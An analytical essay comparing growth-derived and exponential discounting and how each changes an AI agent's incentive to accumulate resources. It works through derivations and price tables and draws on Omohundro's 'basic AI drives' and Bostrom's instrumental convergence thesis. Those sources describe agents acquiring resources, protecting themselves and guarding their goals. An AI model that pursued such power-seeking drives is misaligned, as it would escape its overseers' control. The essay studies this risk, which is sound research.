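# Growth-derived versus exponential discounting: how each changes what an AI agent gains from accumulating resources

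## The question and the ideas it needs

Discounting means giving a later reward less weight than an equal reward that arrives sooner. Economists use it to describe how people save and spend, and engineers build it into many AI agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Both fields usually use exponential discounting, in which the weight falls by the same proportion in every period, and that proportion is chosen in advance. In growth-derived discounting, the weight is instead deduced from the circumstances of the choice, assuming that the decision maker picks whichever option makes its wealth grow faster. The difference may matter for a long-standing worry that nearly all capable AI agents would have reason to accumulate money, energy and computing power, whatever their goals.

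Suppose an AI agent can start its task with the computers it has and deliver a result in one year that is worth 100, as measured by its goal. Alternatively, it can spend ten years acquiring more computing capacity first and deliver a result worth 200 in year eleven. It should acquire the capacity first if it weights all years equally, but start the task now if it gives weight only to the next few years. The choice depends on how much value a result loses by arriving ten years later. If it loses less than half, acquiring the capacity first is better.

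The discount function, δ(D), measures that loss. Multiplying a payment that arrives D later by δ(D) gives the earlier payment the agent would accept instead. D is the delay between the two payments, and H, the horizon, is the time from the decision to the earlier payment. Both terms are from *Microfoundations of Discounting* (Adamou, Berman and colleagues, 2020), the paper that growth-derived discounting comes from. In the example, H is one year and D is ten years, and the agent should acquire the computers if δ(10) is above one half.

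### Exponential discounting and the effective horizon

The exponential form goes back to a 1937 article by Paul Samuelson. His model multiplies a person's satisfaction at a time t from now by e^(−ρt), then adds up the results over time. The time preference rate, ρ, is the speed at which concern for later satisfaction falls. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes how this one number replaced a century of psychological explanations for why people save or fail to. Samuelson himself called the assumption that people maximise such a sum "completely arbitrary", and *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) argues that he needed it only as a step towards measuring utility. Frederick and colleagues think economists still adopted the form largely because it was simple and looked like the formula for compound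 interest.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, uses the same function in discrete steps. A reward t steps ahead gets the weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The two notations are equivalent when γ = e^(−ρ), or ρ = ln(1/γ), so a discount factor of 0.95 per year corresponds to a time preference rate of about 5.13% per year. Economists who work in discrete periods often write the factor as 1/(1 + ρ) instead. At a rate of 5%, this gives 0.952 rather than 0.951, and the difference compounds to about 13% after a hundred years.

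*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) measures how far ahead such an agent looks by its effective horizon, the number of steps after which no more than half of the total discount weight remains. For exponential discounting, this equals ln 2 / ln(1/γ). With γ = 0.95, that is 0.693/0.0513, or about 13.5 steps (14 if only whole steps count). Hutter also defines a "quasi-horizon", 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps for the same agent, so horizons from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same definition. The length of a step matters even more. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is about 69 years if each step is a year, but only 69 seconds if each step is a second.

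Here is the choice about computers under three discount factors, with steps of one year.

| γ | ρ per year | Effective horizon | δ(10) | Earlier result worth as much as 200 ten years later | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10.5% | 6.6 years | 0.35 | 70 | Do the task |
| 0.95 | 5.1% | 13.5 years | 0.60 | 120 | Acquire computers |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 69 years | 0.90 | 181 | Acquire computers |

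The switch comes at γ = 0.933, where the effective horizon is exactly ten years. An exponential weight halves over each effective horizon, so doubling the result makes up for a wait of that length but no longer. This shortcut works only for exponential discounting. The horizon H did not affect the calculations, because for an exponential discounter only the delay between the two results matters.

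Leaving out discounting altogether also causes a problem. Hutter describes an agent that receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k if it stops waiting at step k, and nothing before then. Waiting one more step always increases the reward slightly, so without discounting, an agent with a fixed lifetime does best to stop at its last step, while an agent with an unlimited lifetime waits forever and receives nothing. If the waiting consists of acquiring computers, this second agent keeps acquiring them and never starts its task. Discounting gives it a best time to stop: step 5 with γ = 0.95, and step 32 with γ = 0.999.

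### Three reasons to discount

Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" for the narrower case of preferring satisfaction now to satisfaction later. The two are easy to confuse because different reasons can produce the same discount curve. Three reasons matter for an agent that might accumulate resources: impatience, the chance that it won't be there to collect, and the return it forgoes by waiting.

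Impatience is a feature of the agent's preferences. An impatient agent gives less weight to a later reward simply because it is later, even when the reward is certain and nothing useful could happen in the meantime. The mathematician Frank Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" in people. In an artificial agent, it may just be a setting that a programmer chose because training ran well with it.

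The risk that an agent won't be around to collect a reward is a fact about its prospects. If an agent has a 5% chance each year of being switched off and maximises expected reward, it weights next year's reward by 0.95 and the following year's by 0.95², as if γ were 0.95. John Rae, the Scottish economist who began the study of the subject in 1834, thought that dangerous work and unhealthy climates made people spend freely, and wrote that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals." A sailor who moved to a safe job would save more without any change of character.

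The return an agent gives up by waiting depends on what it could do with an early payment. Suppose the payments are money, and the agent's existing wealth grows at a background rate r of 5.13% a year when reinvested. A payment of 100 in year one becomes 167 by year eleven, so a payment of 200 in year eleven is better. If r is 8%, the 100 becomes 223 and the early payment is better. The agent is neither impatient nor at risk in either case.

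*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* concludes that someone who discounts the future because of mortality or the growth of capital is discounting for those things and not for time itself. Samuelson's model also separates impatience from forgone return. In Fievet's reconstruction, a person receives an initial sum, discounts later satisfaction at the rate ρ (Samuelson wrote π), and earns interest at a separate rate r on whatever is unspent. Under the best plan, the satisfaction from one more unit of spending is proportional to e^((ρ − r)t). When r is higher than ρ, this quantity falls over time. Since extra spending normally brings less satisfaction the more one already spends, a falling value means that spending rises, so the person saves early in order to spend more later. When ρ is higher than r, the person spends more early on. Saving therefore depends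 on the gap between the two rates, and merging them into one "discount rate" hides that gap.

In growth-derived discounting, the reason to discount a later payment is the return forgone by waiting for it. Adamou and colleagues assume that both payments are certain, which removes risk, and that the decision maker prefers faster growth but has no preference about time itself. They obtain no discounting, exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting, or a mixture of exponential and hyperbolic, depending on how wealth grows and the period over which they measure growth. In the exponential case, the discount function is e^(−rD), which is Samuelson's curve with the growth rate of wealth, r, in place of ρ.

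Because of that resemblance, someone who measured only the steepness of an agent's discount curve could get its incentive to accumulate resources backwards. An agent with a high ρ puts little weight on the future, so it has little reason to build up capacity for it. An agent with a high r discounts just as steeply, but because the resources it already has are multiplying quickly, which gives it little reason to stop gathering them. This conclusion about incentives is an inference from the model, since Adamou and colleagues write about people and money, not AI agents.

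### Why resources are on the list

The worry about accumulation is that an AI agent may seek resources as a means to its other goals. A thing has final value for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it helps the agent get something else. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include acquiring resources, self-protection, self-improvement and guarding one's goals against change.

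Omohundro's standard example is a robot that wants only to play chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains that the robot needs computing power for its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has reason to get more of both. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) lists space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources, because having more of them helps with almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to a conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources make for better chess, then the player should try to get more resources.

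The conditional is hard to dispute, but it leaves out time. The robot may play less chess during the years it spends raising money, and whether that trade is worthwhile is the same problem as the one with the computers. Omohundro does consider time in his 2013 essay, where he points out that an agent will want resources quickly because it can then use them for longer and can keep rivals from taking them first. That is a reason to acquire resources early rather than late, but it does not settle how much of its final goal the agent should put off to acquire them.

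The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name and wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, attaining several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it.

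Resource acquisition is on Bostrom's list because a mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Extra computing power could run the agent's mind faster and for longer, and extra material could go into backups and defences. He adds that gathering resources would become much easier for an agent that could build self-reproducing space probes, but that an agent without an easy way to acquire resources "may often find it not cost-effective" to invest in getting more. An agent that must give up ten years of work to get its computers is in or near this position.

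Two of Bostrom's footnotes discuss discounting, and they seem at first to conflict. In one, he allows that a very high discount rate could discourage an agent from investing in new technology. In the other, he concludes that an agent that discounts exponentially would not stop expanding, even though the speed of light limits how fast its resources can grow. The present value of a probe launched in 100 million years is minute, but so is the present cost of launching it, because the same discount factor reduces both.

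The two remarks are consistent if we distinguish when an investment is made from how long it takes to pay off. Consider an outlay of 100 that returns 200 ten years later. It is worth making with γ = 0.95 but not with γ = 0.90, whether the agent makes it today or in a thousand years. A high discount rate therefore rules out slow investments, but an investment worth making now does not stop being worth making later. This reasoning relies on exponential discounting, in which only the delay matters. Some of the growth-derived functions also depend on the horizon H, so Bostrom's second footnote does not automatically apply to them.

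Philosophers still disagree about how much of the thesis is true. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires would bias a rational agent towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance, but does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats resources as a form of power and concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict rather little, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Tarsney also notes that existing theorems about power-seeking in reinforcement learning assume an agent that maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards. We can therefore ask what happens to their results when the discount function comes from a different source.

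### The order of the analysis

No published work appears to apply growth-derived discounting to the accumulation of resources by AI agents, so every step that joins the two literatures is an inference. The analyst first derives the discount function from the growth rate of wealth, then uses both it and an exponential function to value a resource that yields something every year for a long time. An agent may value a resource highly and still spend it, so the analyst next has to ask whether the agent spends what it gathers or keeps accumulating. This step includes the risk of loss and shutdown, which changes both the value of the resource and the reasons for holding it. Some discount functions also lead an agent to abandon earlier plans as dates come closer, so the analyst has to check whether the agent would follow through on a plan to accumulate for decades. The analyst can then determine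 which of the power-seeking theorems depend on the discount function. The last step is to examine whether the growth of wealth can stand in for a goal unrelated to wealth, such as playing chess, and what measurements show about how real decision makers, including AI systems, discount.

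## Deriving the discount function from the growth rate of wealth

Adamou and colleagues, who published their model in the journal *Decision Analysis* in August 2021, consider two ways for wealth to grow and two periods over which to measure the growth. Each of the four combinations has its own discount function.

### The choice and what it leaves open

An agent with wealth x₀ must choose between a certain payment of A at the end of the horizon H and a larger certain payment of B after a further delay D. The analyst works out how fast the agent's wealth would grow under each option. The discount function δ(D) is the ratio A/B at which the two growth rates are equal, so the agent is indifferent between the payments.

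How the growth rate is calculated depends on the dynamics of wealth. Under additive dynamics, wealth changes by amounts that do not depend on its size, as when a worker saves part of a wage and earns no interest. The growth rate is then the gain in wealth divided by the time it took, in dollars per year. Under multiplicative dynamics, wealth grows in proportion to its size, as when an investor reinvests every return. The growth rate is then the gain in the natural logarithm of wealth divided by the time it took, in per cent per year.

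The wrong measure of growth can make steady growth look uneven. Suppose $1,000 grows at a steady 5% a year, compounded continuously. The logarithmic growth rate is 5% in every year, but the additive rate is $51 in the first year and $139 in the twenty-first. Adamou and colleagues therefore choose the measure to fit how wealth grows, so that steady growth always has a constant rate.

The calculation also depends on the time frame, as the paper's example of two workers shows. Denise is a day labourer who chooses a job each evening for the following day. The jobs differ in pay and length, but she can do only one a day, so a short job just gets her home sooner. Fiona is a freelancer whose projects last from a few days to many months. She gets paid when she finishes a project and can then start another, so a short project brings her next choice forward. Denise's time frame is fixed, so her growth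 period is H + D whichever payment she takes. Fiona's is adaptive, so her growth period is H if she takes the early payment and H + D if she takes the later one.

The AI agent deciding whether to acquire computers first is like Fiona if an early result lets it take on another task, and like Denise if it can't start anything else before year eleven.

### Fixed time frame: no discounting or exponential discounting

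We start with additive dynamics, where k is the agent's other income per year. At the later date the agent has x₀ + k(H + D) + A if it chose the early payment, and x₀ + k(H + D) + B if it chose the later one. Subtracting x₀ and dividing by H + D gives growth rates of k + A/(H + D) and k + B/(H + D). These rates differ only in the payment amounts, so the agent takes the larger payment however long it has to wait. Adamou and colleagues call the discount function undefined here because they consider only cases where B is larger than A, so the agent is never indifferent. If we allow equal payments, the agent is indifferent when A = B, so δ = 1 at every delay.

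Under multiplicative dynamics, the agent reinvests the early payment at its background growth rate r. At the later date it has x₀e^(r(H + D)) + Ae^(rD) or x₀e^(r(H + D)) + B. Both options start from the same wealth and run for the same time, so the one with the larger final sum has the higher growth rate. The two are equal when Ae^(rD) = B, which gives

δ(D) = e^(−rD).

This discount function doesn't depend on the horizon or the agent's initial wealth. It is both growth-derived and exponential, so the two categories overlap. The argument for it is not new. Adamou and colleagues point out that economists already derive exponential discounting of money by assuming that the recipient can invest an early payment at a riskless rate of interest.

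Since r is the agent's own return, the discounting changes when the return does. If better hardware raises the agent's return from 5% to 20% a year, δ(10) falls from 0.61 to 0.14, but if a programmer has set the discount factor γ, the same upgrade leaves the discounting unchanged. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, an analyst would have to vary the return and check whether the discount curve changes.

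With a fixed time frame, the growth criterion is a very weak assumption, because any agent that prefers more wealth to less at the later date would make the same choices, whether or not it cares about growth rates. The criterion leads to different choices only when the time frame is adaptive.

### Adaptive time frame: the hyperbola and the hybrid

With an adaptive time frame and additive dynamics, the growth rates are k + A/H and k + B/(H + D). Other income cancels again, and the agent compares payment per unit of waiting time. Setting the rates equal gives

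δ(D) = H/(H + D) = 1/(1 + D/H).

This discount function is a hyperbola in the delay, D. Psychologists often fit the curve 1/(1 + κD) to people's choices and treat κ as a measure of personal impatience. Here κ is 1/H, so the analyst can calculate it from the dates without knowing the agent's psychology.

The discounting can be very steep. A payment of 100 in year one is worth 100 per year of waiting, so a payment in year eleven must be 1,100 to match it. An agent that takes 100 every year for eleven years collects the same total.

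Under multiplicative dynamics, the growth rates are

r + (1/H) ln(1 + A/(x₀e^(rH))) for the early payment, and

r + (1/(H + D)) ln(1 + B/(x₀e^(r(H + D)))) for the later one.

If both payments are small compared with the agent's wealth, ln(1 + ε) is close to ε, and setting the rates equal gives

δ(D) ≈ e^(−rD)/(1 + D/H).

This hybrid is the exponential function multiplied by the hyperbola. An agent that waits loses both the return on the early payment and the chance to move on to another payment.

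Adamou and colleagues describe the hybrid as close to a hyperbola for short delays and close to an exponential for long ones. At long delays, this is true of the proportional rate at which the hybrid falls, r + 1/(H + D), which approaches r as the delay grows, but not of its level relative to e^(−rD). With a horizon of one year and r at 5.13%, the hybrid is 0.054 at a delay of ten years, while e^(−rD) is 0.60. Replacing the hybrid with the exponential at that delay would therefore overstate the value of the later payment elevenfold.

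The table uses the same return and a delay of ten years.

| Dynamics | Time frame | δ(D) | Later payment that matches 100 in year 1 | Later payment that matches 100 in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Fixed | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Multiplicative | Fixed | e^(−rD) | 167 | 167 |
| Additive | Adaptive | H/(H + D) | 1,100 | 200 |
| Multiplicative, small payments | Adaptive | e^(−rD)/(1 + D/H) | 1,837 | 334 |

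If we treat its results as payments, the agent offered 100 in year one or 200 in year eleven should wait if its time frame is fixed and take the 100 if its time frame is adaptive. In this example, the time frame matters much more than the dynamics. Under an adaptive time frame, the choice also depends on the horizon, so an agent can change its mind about the same two payments as their dates approach.

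### How wealth changes the choice

The exact growth rates depend on the agent's wealth, which the small-payment formula leaves out. Adamou and colleagues consider a choice between $1,000 in one year and $2,500 in two years, with r at 3% a year, multiplicative dynamics and an adaptive time frame. For an agent with $500, the growth rates are about 1.1 per year for the early payment and 0.9 for the later one, so it takes the $1,000. For an agent with $5,500, they are 0.19 and 0.21, so it waits for the $2,500. The preference switches at a wealth of about $2,277.

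The reason becomes clear when we compare how much each payment multiplies the agent's wealth, leaving aside the 3% return. For the agent with $500, the $1,000 multiplies wealth by 2.94 in one year. Growth at that rate for two years would multiply it by 8.6, but the $2,500 multiplies it by only 5.7 over two years. For the agent with $5,500, two years of growth at the rate provided by the $1,000 would multiply wealth by 1.38, less than the 1.43 provided by the $2,500.

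Because the horizon and the delay are both one year here, the exact condition is also simple. Rearranging the growth rates, the later payment that matches A is

B = 2Ae^r + A²/x₀.

The term 2Ae^r does not depend on wealth and equals $2,061, the same answer the small-payment formula gives. The term A²/x₀ does depend on wealth, and is $2,000 for the agent with $500 and $182 for the agent with $5,500. The poorer agent therefore requires $4,061 to wait and the richer one $2,243, so only the richer agent would wait for the offer of $2,500. No agent, however wealthy, would wait for less than $2,061. For an agent with $100,000, the wealth term is only $10, so the payments count as small.

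This wealth effect appears only if the agent's opportunities grow in proportion to its wealth, which is a strong assumption. A second payment of $1,000 would not multiply the poorer agent's wealth by 2.94 again, because the agent would no longer be poor. If the offer stayed at $1,000 a year, two payments with interest would come to $2,030, less than the $2,500, and even the agent with $500 should wait. By inference, an AI agent whose opportunities did grow in proportion to its wealth would become more willing to wait for large payments as it accumulated resources.

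Adamou and colleagues cite studies in which richer people discount less steeply, which is consistent with their model, but patience may also have made those people rich. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, offer another explanation. In their model, an agent whose consumption is barely above the minimum it needs can hardly save, however much it cares about the future. Someone using standard methods to estimate its discount rate from its choices would get a very high figure.

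### When an adaptive time frame is appropriate

As the horizon H approaches zero, the growth rate A/H increases without limit. One dollar received in one second is a rate of about $31.6 million a year, so the additive formula ranks it above $30 million received in a year. Adamou and colleagues acknowledge that the model becomes less realistic at such short horizons. They attribute this to an implicit assumption that the agent could sustain the growth rate by repeating the same choice, which nobody can do with a one-second offer. They agree with Alex Kacelnik, who studies animal behaviour, that the way animals discount one-off rewards evolved for choices that recur. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (Berman and Kirstein, 2021) extends the idea to payments with uncertain dates, where the growth rate is what the agent would get by repeating the gamble indefinitely.

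In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin raise the related objection that it is unclear how to reconcile maximising payoff per unit of time with the more conventional aim of maximising total payoff. The two aims agree when a choice recurs over a long period, because the agent with the highest rate also ends up with the highest total. They can conflict when the choice occurs once. An agent that will receive only one payment, and has no use for the time in between, gets more from 200 in year eleven than from 100 in year one. An adaptive time frame is therefore appropriate only if taking the early payment frees the agent to earn again at a similar rate. An AI agent that sells computing services by the month might meet this condition, but one with a single opportunity to acquire a data centre would not.

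The neuroscientists Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, model the repetition explicitly. Their agent goes round a cycle, spending some time on the pursuit in question and the rest on other things, and it maximises its average reward over the whole cycle. Suppose the pursuit takes time T and pays R, while the rest of the cycle takes time S and pays Q. The immediate reward that would be just as good as the pursuit is

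(R − TQ/S) × S/(S + T).

If the rest of the cycle pays nothing, the pursuit is worth a fraction S/(S + T) of its reward. This has the same form as the hyperbola H/(H + D), with the time spent on other things, S, in place of the horizon, H. Because S need not shrink as a payment comes closer, the value of an imminent payment no longer grows without limit.

Income from elsewhere also has a different effect in this model. It lowers the value of the pursuit, because the agent stops earning it during the pursuit. With R = 4, T = 4 and S = 3, the pursuit is worth 1.71 if the rest of the cycle pays nothing, but only 1.31 if the rest pays 0.7, as in an example that Sutlief and colleagues use. In the formulas of Adamou and colleagues, the other income k cancelled because it continued whichever payment the agent took. An analyst should check whether other income continues before leaving it out. The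 agent with the computers, for example, may earn nothing from its ordinary tasks during the ten years it spends acquiring capacity.

### Rival derivations of the hyperbola

Researchers have also derived hyperbolic discounting from risk. Peter Sozou (1998) gave the best-known derivation, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) restates it for reinforcement learning. If an agent faces a constant and known hazard λ, such as a fixed risk of being switched off, it survives until time t with probability e^(−λt), so it discounts exponentially with γ = e^(−λ).

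Sozou's agent does not know λ. If its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean m, it has to average the survival probability over all the possible hazards:

∫ (1/m)e^(−λ/m) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + mt).

An agent facing a known hazard of 5% a year has a 0.7% chance of surviving for a hundred years. If the hazard is unknown but averages 5%, the chance rises to 17%, because the agent might live in a much safer world than average. Tannira and Bettencourt give a more general version, (1 + mt/n)^(−n), where a larger n means a narrower range of possible hazards. The function is a simple hyperbola when n = 1 and approaches an exponential as n increases.

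The result is closely related to the growth-derived hyperbola. For two future payments, the ratio of Sozou's survival probabilities is

(H + 1/m)/(H + 1/m + D),

which is H/(H + D) with 1/m added to the horizon. The numbers can still be far apart. With a mean hazard of 5% a year, a horizon of one year and a delay of ten, this ratio is 0.68, while H/(H + D) is 0.09.

Dasgupta and Maskin instead make the date of the reward uncertain. They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries contain more calories but will probably ripen later, and either fruit might ripen early. As time passes with nothing ripe, the chance of an early meal declines. This reduces the value of waiting for the blackberries more, because they are the bigger meal. The bird may therefore start by watching the blackberries and switch to the raspberries as their expected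 ripening date approaches.

They argue that Sozou's model cannot explain this kind of switch and predicts the opposite, because an agent that has survived for a while should conclude that the hazard is low and become more patient. If the agent updates its beliefs exactly, the ratio above does not change, because as time passes H gets shorter and 1/m gets longer by the same amount. Their main point still holds, since the agent has no reason to switch to the earlier reward.

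Adamou and colleagues object that explanations based on risk add uncertainty to a problem that explicitly excludes it, and that only particular kinds of uncertainty produce a hyperbola. The objection is strong for experiments in which payment is practically certain, but weaker for an AI agent that its operators might switch off. The growth-based explanation also has conditions, since it requires an adaptive time frame and recurring choices. A hyperbolic curve is therefore not enough to show that an agent is maximising growth. An analyst could test for this by changing the agent's risks and how soon it is free to earn again, one at a time.

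### Extending the result to other growth laws

Many agents' wealth will grow neither linearly nor exponentially. An agent that buys computers may put the first thousand to better use than the next thousand. Adamou and colleagues note that other dynamics would lead to other discount functions, but they work out only the additive and multiplicative cases. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2026) show how to define a growth rate more generally, by looking for a function v(x) of wealth that rises at a constant average rate. This function is wealth itself under additive dynamics and the logarithm of wealth under multiplicative dynamics. The derivation below uses this idea to extend the discounting model.

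Suppose wealth grows according to dx/dt = F(x), where F is positive, and the agent reinvests everything. Choose v so that its slope is 1/F(x). Then v rises by exactly one unit per unit of time and works like a clock that measures how far the agent has come along its growth path. Let x₁ be the agent's wealth at the earlier date and x₂ its wealth at the later date, without either payment. A small payment A at the earlier date moves the clock forward by A/F(x₁), the time the agent would have needed to earn that amount. A small payment B at the later date moves it forward by B/F(x₂). With a fixed time frame, the agent is indifferent when these two head starts are equal, so

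δ = F(x₁)/F(x₂).

If the agent earns 5 a day at the earlier date and 10 a day at the later date, the later payment counts for half as much, because it saves the agent half as much time.

The formula reproduces the earlier results. If F is constant, δ = 1, and if F(x) = rx, δ = e^(−rD). If the agent has both a wage and investments, so that F(x) = k + rx, δ is still e^(−rD), so adding a steady wage to investment income doesn't change the discount function. With an adaptive time frame, the agent divides each head start by the time it took, which multiplies δ by H/(H + D). This gives the hyperbola when F is constant and the hybrid when F(x) = rx.

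As the delay D increases, δ falls at the proportional rate F′(x), because F(x) grows at that rate along the agent's path. F′(x) is the marginal return, the amount that one more unit of wealth adds to the speed of growth. It is easily confused with the average return, F(x)/x, because the two are equal when growth is exponential. Suppose an agent has wealth of 100 and F(x) = 0.5√x, so it earns 5 a year. Its average return is 5%, but its marginal return is 2.5%. Ten years later its wealth is 156 and it earns 6.25 a year, so δ(10) = 5/6.25 = 0.80. Discounting at the initial average return of 5% would give 0.61. For this growth law, δ is 1/(1 + D/40), which is a hyperbola even though the time frame is fixed and there is no risk.

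The marginal return can also be negative. Suppose wealth x cannot exceed 1,000 and grows by 0.1x(1 − x/1,000) per year. An agent with 600 gains 24 a year, but ten years later it has 803 and gains only 15.8 a year, so δ(10) is 24/15.8, or 1.52. The agent would rather receive a small payment later, because an early one mostly brings it sooner to a ceiling it was already approaching. If the agent can set a payment aside without investing it, δ cannot rise above 1.

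Tannira and Bettencourt's model parallels this derivation. A stock of size s grows at the rate h(s) while the agent consumes part of it, and a small extra unit left in the stock multiplies by exp(∫h′(s)dt). If the agent consumes nothing, this factor equals the ratio of growth speeds, F(x₂)/F(x₁). If the agent consumes, the factor still holds but the ratio may not. For example, an agent that consumes exactly what its stock produces has constant wealth, so h(s) is the same at both dates and the ratio is 1, but an extra unit left invested would still compound at the marginal return h′(s). For an agent that spends some of its resources, the analyst should therefore discount at h′(s) instead of using the ratio.

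A high return also has opposite effects in the two models. It is a reason to wait in Tannira and Bettencourt's model, where the agent already owns the asset and decides when to cash it in. In Adamou and colleagues' model, the agent decides when to receive a payment, so a high return is a reason to take the early one and invest it.

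## Pricing a long-lasting resource under each discount function

A data centre or a solar farm yields something every year, so its value depends on the weight an agent gives to each year's payment. In this section, the example is a resource that yields 1 a year for ever, starting at the end of the horizon H. Its price is the single payment at that date that the agent would accept in place of the resource.

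### Fixing the rates and the horizon first

The weights depend on r, ρ and H, so an analyst who chooses all three freely can produce any ranking. For a payment delayed by ten years, the hybrid with r = 5% and H = 10 gives a weight of 0.30. An agent looks less patient than the hybrid if its discount factor is assumed to be 0.80, which gives a weight of 0.11, and more patient if the factor is assumed to be 0.99, which gives 0.90. Before comparing weights, the analyst should therefore take r from the agent's actual return, H from the dates of the choice and ρ from the discount factor the agent's designers chose.

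Here are the weights on one payment when r and ρ are both 5% a year and H is one year.

| Delay | Exponential | Hyperbola | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.607 | 0.091 | 0.055 |
| 50 years | 0.082 | 0.020 | 0.0016 |
| 100 years | 0.0067 | 0.0099 | 0.00007 |

The exponential column applies both to an agent with an assumed ρ of 5% and to a growth maximiser with a fixed time frame and a 5% return.

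The hyperbola is far below the exponential at first and overtakes it only after about 90 years. With H = 10, it overtakes after about 25 years. With H = 20 or more, it is higher at every delay, because its initial rate of decline, 1/H, is then at most 5%. The hybrid never overtakes the exponential at the same r, since it is the exponential multiplied by a number below one.

When two discount curves cross, neither is more patient overall. For this reason, Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, calls the question of which kind of discounting is more patient "ill-formed". An analyst can compare their patience only for a particular delay or resource.

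The columns also describe agents in different circumstances. The exponential and the hybrid at the same r differ only in the time frame, so comparing them shows its effect. The hyperbola describes an agent whose wealth does not compound. Its weight at 100 years is high because the agent has nothing profitable to do with an early payment.

### The price of a perpetual income

To price the resource, we add up the weights over all delays. For the exponential, this gives 1/r, or 20. For the hyperbola, the total over a period T is

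H ln(1 + T/H),

which grows without limit as T gets longer. For the hybrid, substituting u = r(H + D) in the integral gives

H e^(rH) E₁(rH), where E₁(z) = ∫ e^(−u)/u du from z to infinity.

E₁ is the exponential integral, which most mathematical software includes. The next table keeps r at 5% and varies how long the resource lasts.

| Resource lasts | Exponential | Hyperbola, H = 1 | Hyperbola, H = 10 | Hybrid, H = 1 | Hybrid, H = 10 |
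|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.9 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 years | 19.9 | 4.6 | 24.0 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 years | 20.0 | 6.9 | 46.2 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| For ever | 20.0 | No limit | No limit | 2.6 | 9.2 |

If these prices are right, the time frame has a very large effect on the incentive to acquire resources. An agent that uses the hybrid with a one-year horizon would pay only about an eighth as much as the exponential agent. Half of its price comes from the first 2.9 years of income, compared with the first 13.9 years for the exponential agent. But the prices for the hyperbola and the hybrid depend on an assumption about adding payments that often fails for this kind of resource.

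The exponential price is very sensitive to r, and 5% is high for a safe investment. *Discounting the distant future* (Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues, 2023) estimates long-run real rates of 1.7% a year for the UK, from government bond and inflation records that begin in 1694, and 2.2% for the US, from records that begin in 1820. Lowering r from 5% to 2% raises the exponential price from 20 to 50, but it raises the hybrid price with H = 1 only from 2.6 to 3.4, because the hybrid price depends mostly on the horizon. The crossing point of the exponential and the hyperbola moves from 90 years to about 280. These estimates are a starting point for an AI agent that has nothing better to invest in than bonds, but an agent's own return could be well above the bond rate.

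Uncertainty about the rate also changes the shape of the discount curve. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 8% forever. The average of the two discount functions gives a payment 100 years later a weight of 0.068, ten times its weight at a known rate of 5%, and the average price of the perpetual income is 31 instead of 20. This average is no longer exponential. Farmer and colleagues explain that at long delays it falls at the 2% rate because the 8% term has almost vanished. In *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational*, Farmer and Geanakoplos argue that uncertain future rates can justify weights that fall as slowly as a power of the delay.

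Another way to compare discount functions is to choose parameters that give a constant perpetual income the same price under each. *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems* (Strulik, 2017) uses this method, taken from Myerson and colleagues, to separate the effects of a curve's shape from those of impatience in general. An exponential agent needs a ρ of about 38.5% to match the hybrid's price of 2.6. The hybrid then has the higher weight at every delay beyond about six years, whereas it had the lower weight at every delay when r was held at 5%.

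Both comparisons are valid, but they answer different questions. Matching the prices is useful for studying the shape of the curve. It can't show how much changing the discount function affects the price of a resource, because it makes the prices equal by construction. *Hyperbolic discounting and endogenous growth* (Strulik, 2015) gives some evidence that the price is the right thing to look at, since it finds that an economy grows at the same rate under either kind of discounting once the prices match.

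### What an infinite price means

An agent that used the hyperbola would put no finite price on a perpetual income, but the total value grows extremely slowly with the resource's lifetime when the horizon, H, is short. A resource must last 485 million years for the total to reach 20 with H = 1, compared with 64 years with H = 10. For a resource that will eventually wear out, the length of the horizon matters much more than whether the total has a limit.

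The infinite total also depends on a detail of the curve that nobody could observe. For the more general hyperbola 1/(1 + αD)^β, Strulik shows that the total is 1/(α(β − 1)) when β is above 1 and infinite otherwise. The growth-derived hyperbola has α = 1/H and β = 1. If H is one year and we raise β to 1.05, the total becomes 20, the same as for the exponential at 5%. The weight on a payment 100 years away falls only from 0.0099 to 0.0079.

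Hutter gives a formula for the effective horizon when weights fall as a power of time. For β = 1.05, its continuous version gives 2^20 − 1 years, so half of this price of 20 comes from income more than a million years away. The first century of income contributes only about 4.1.

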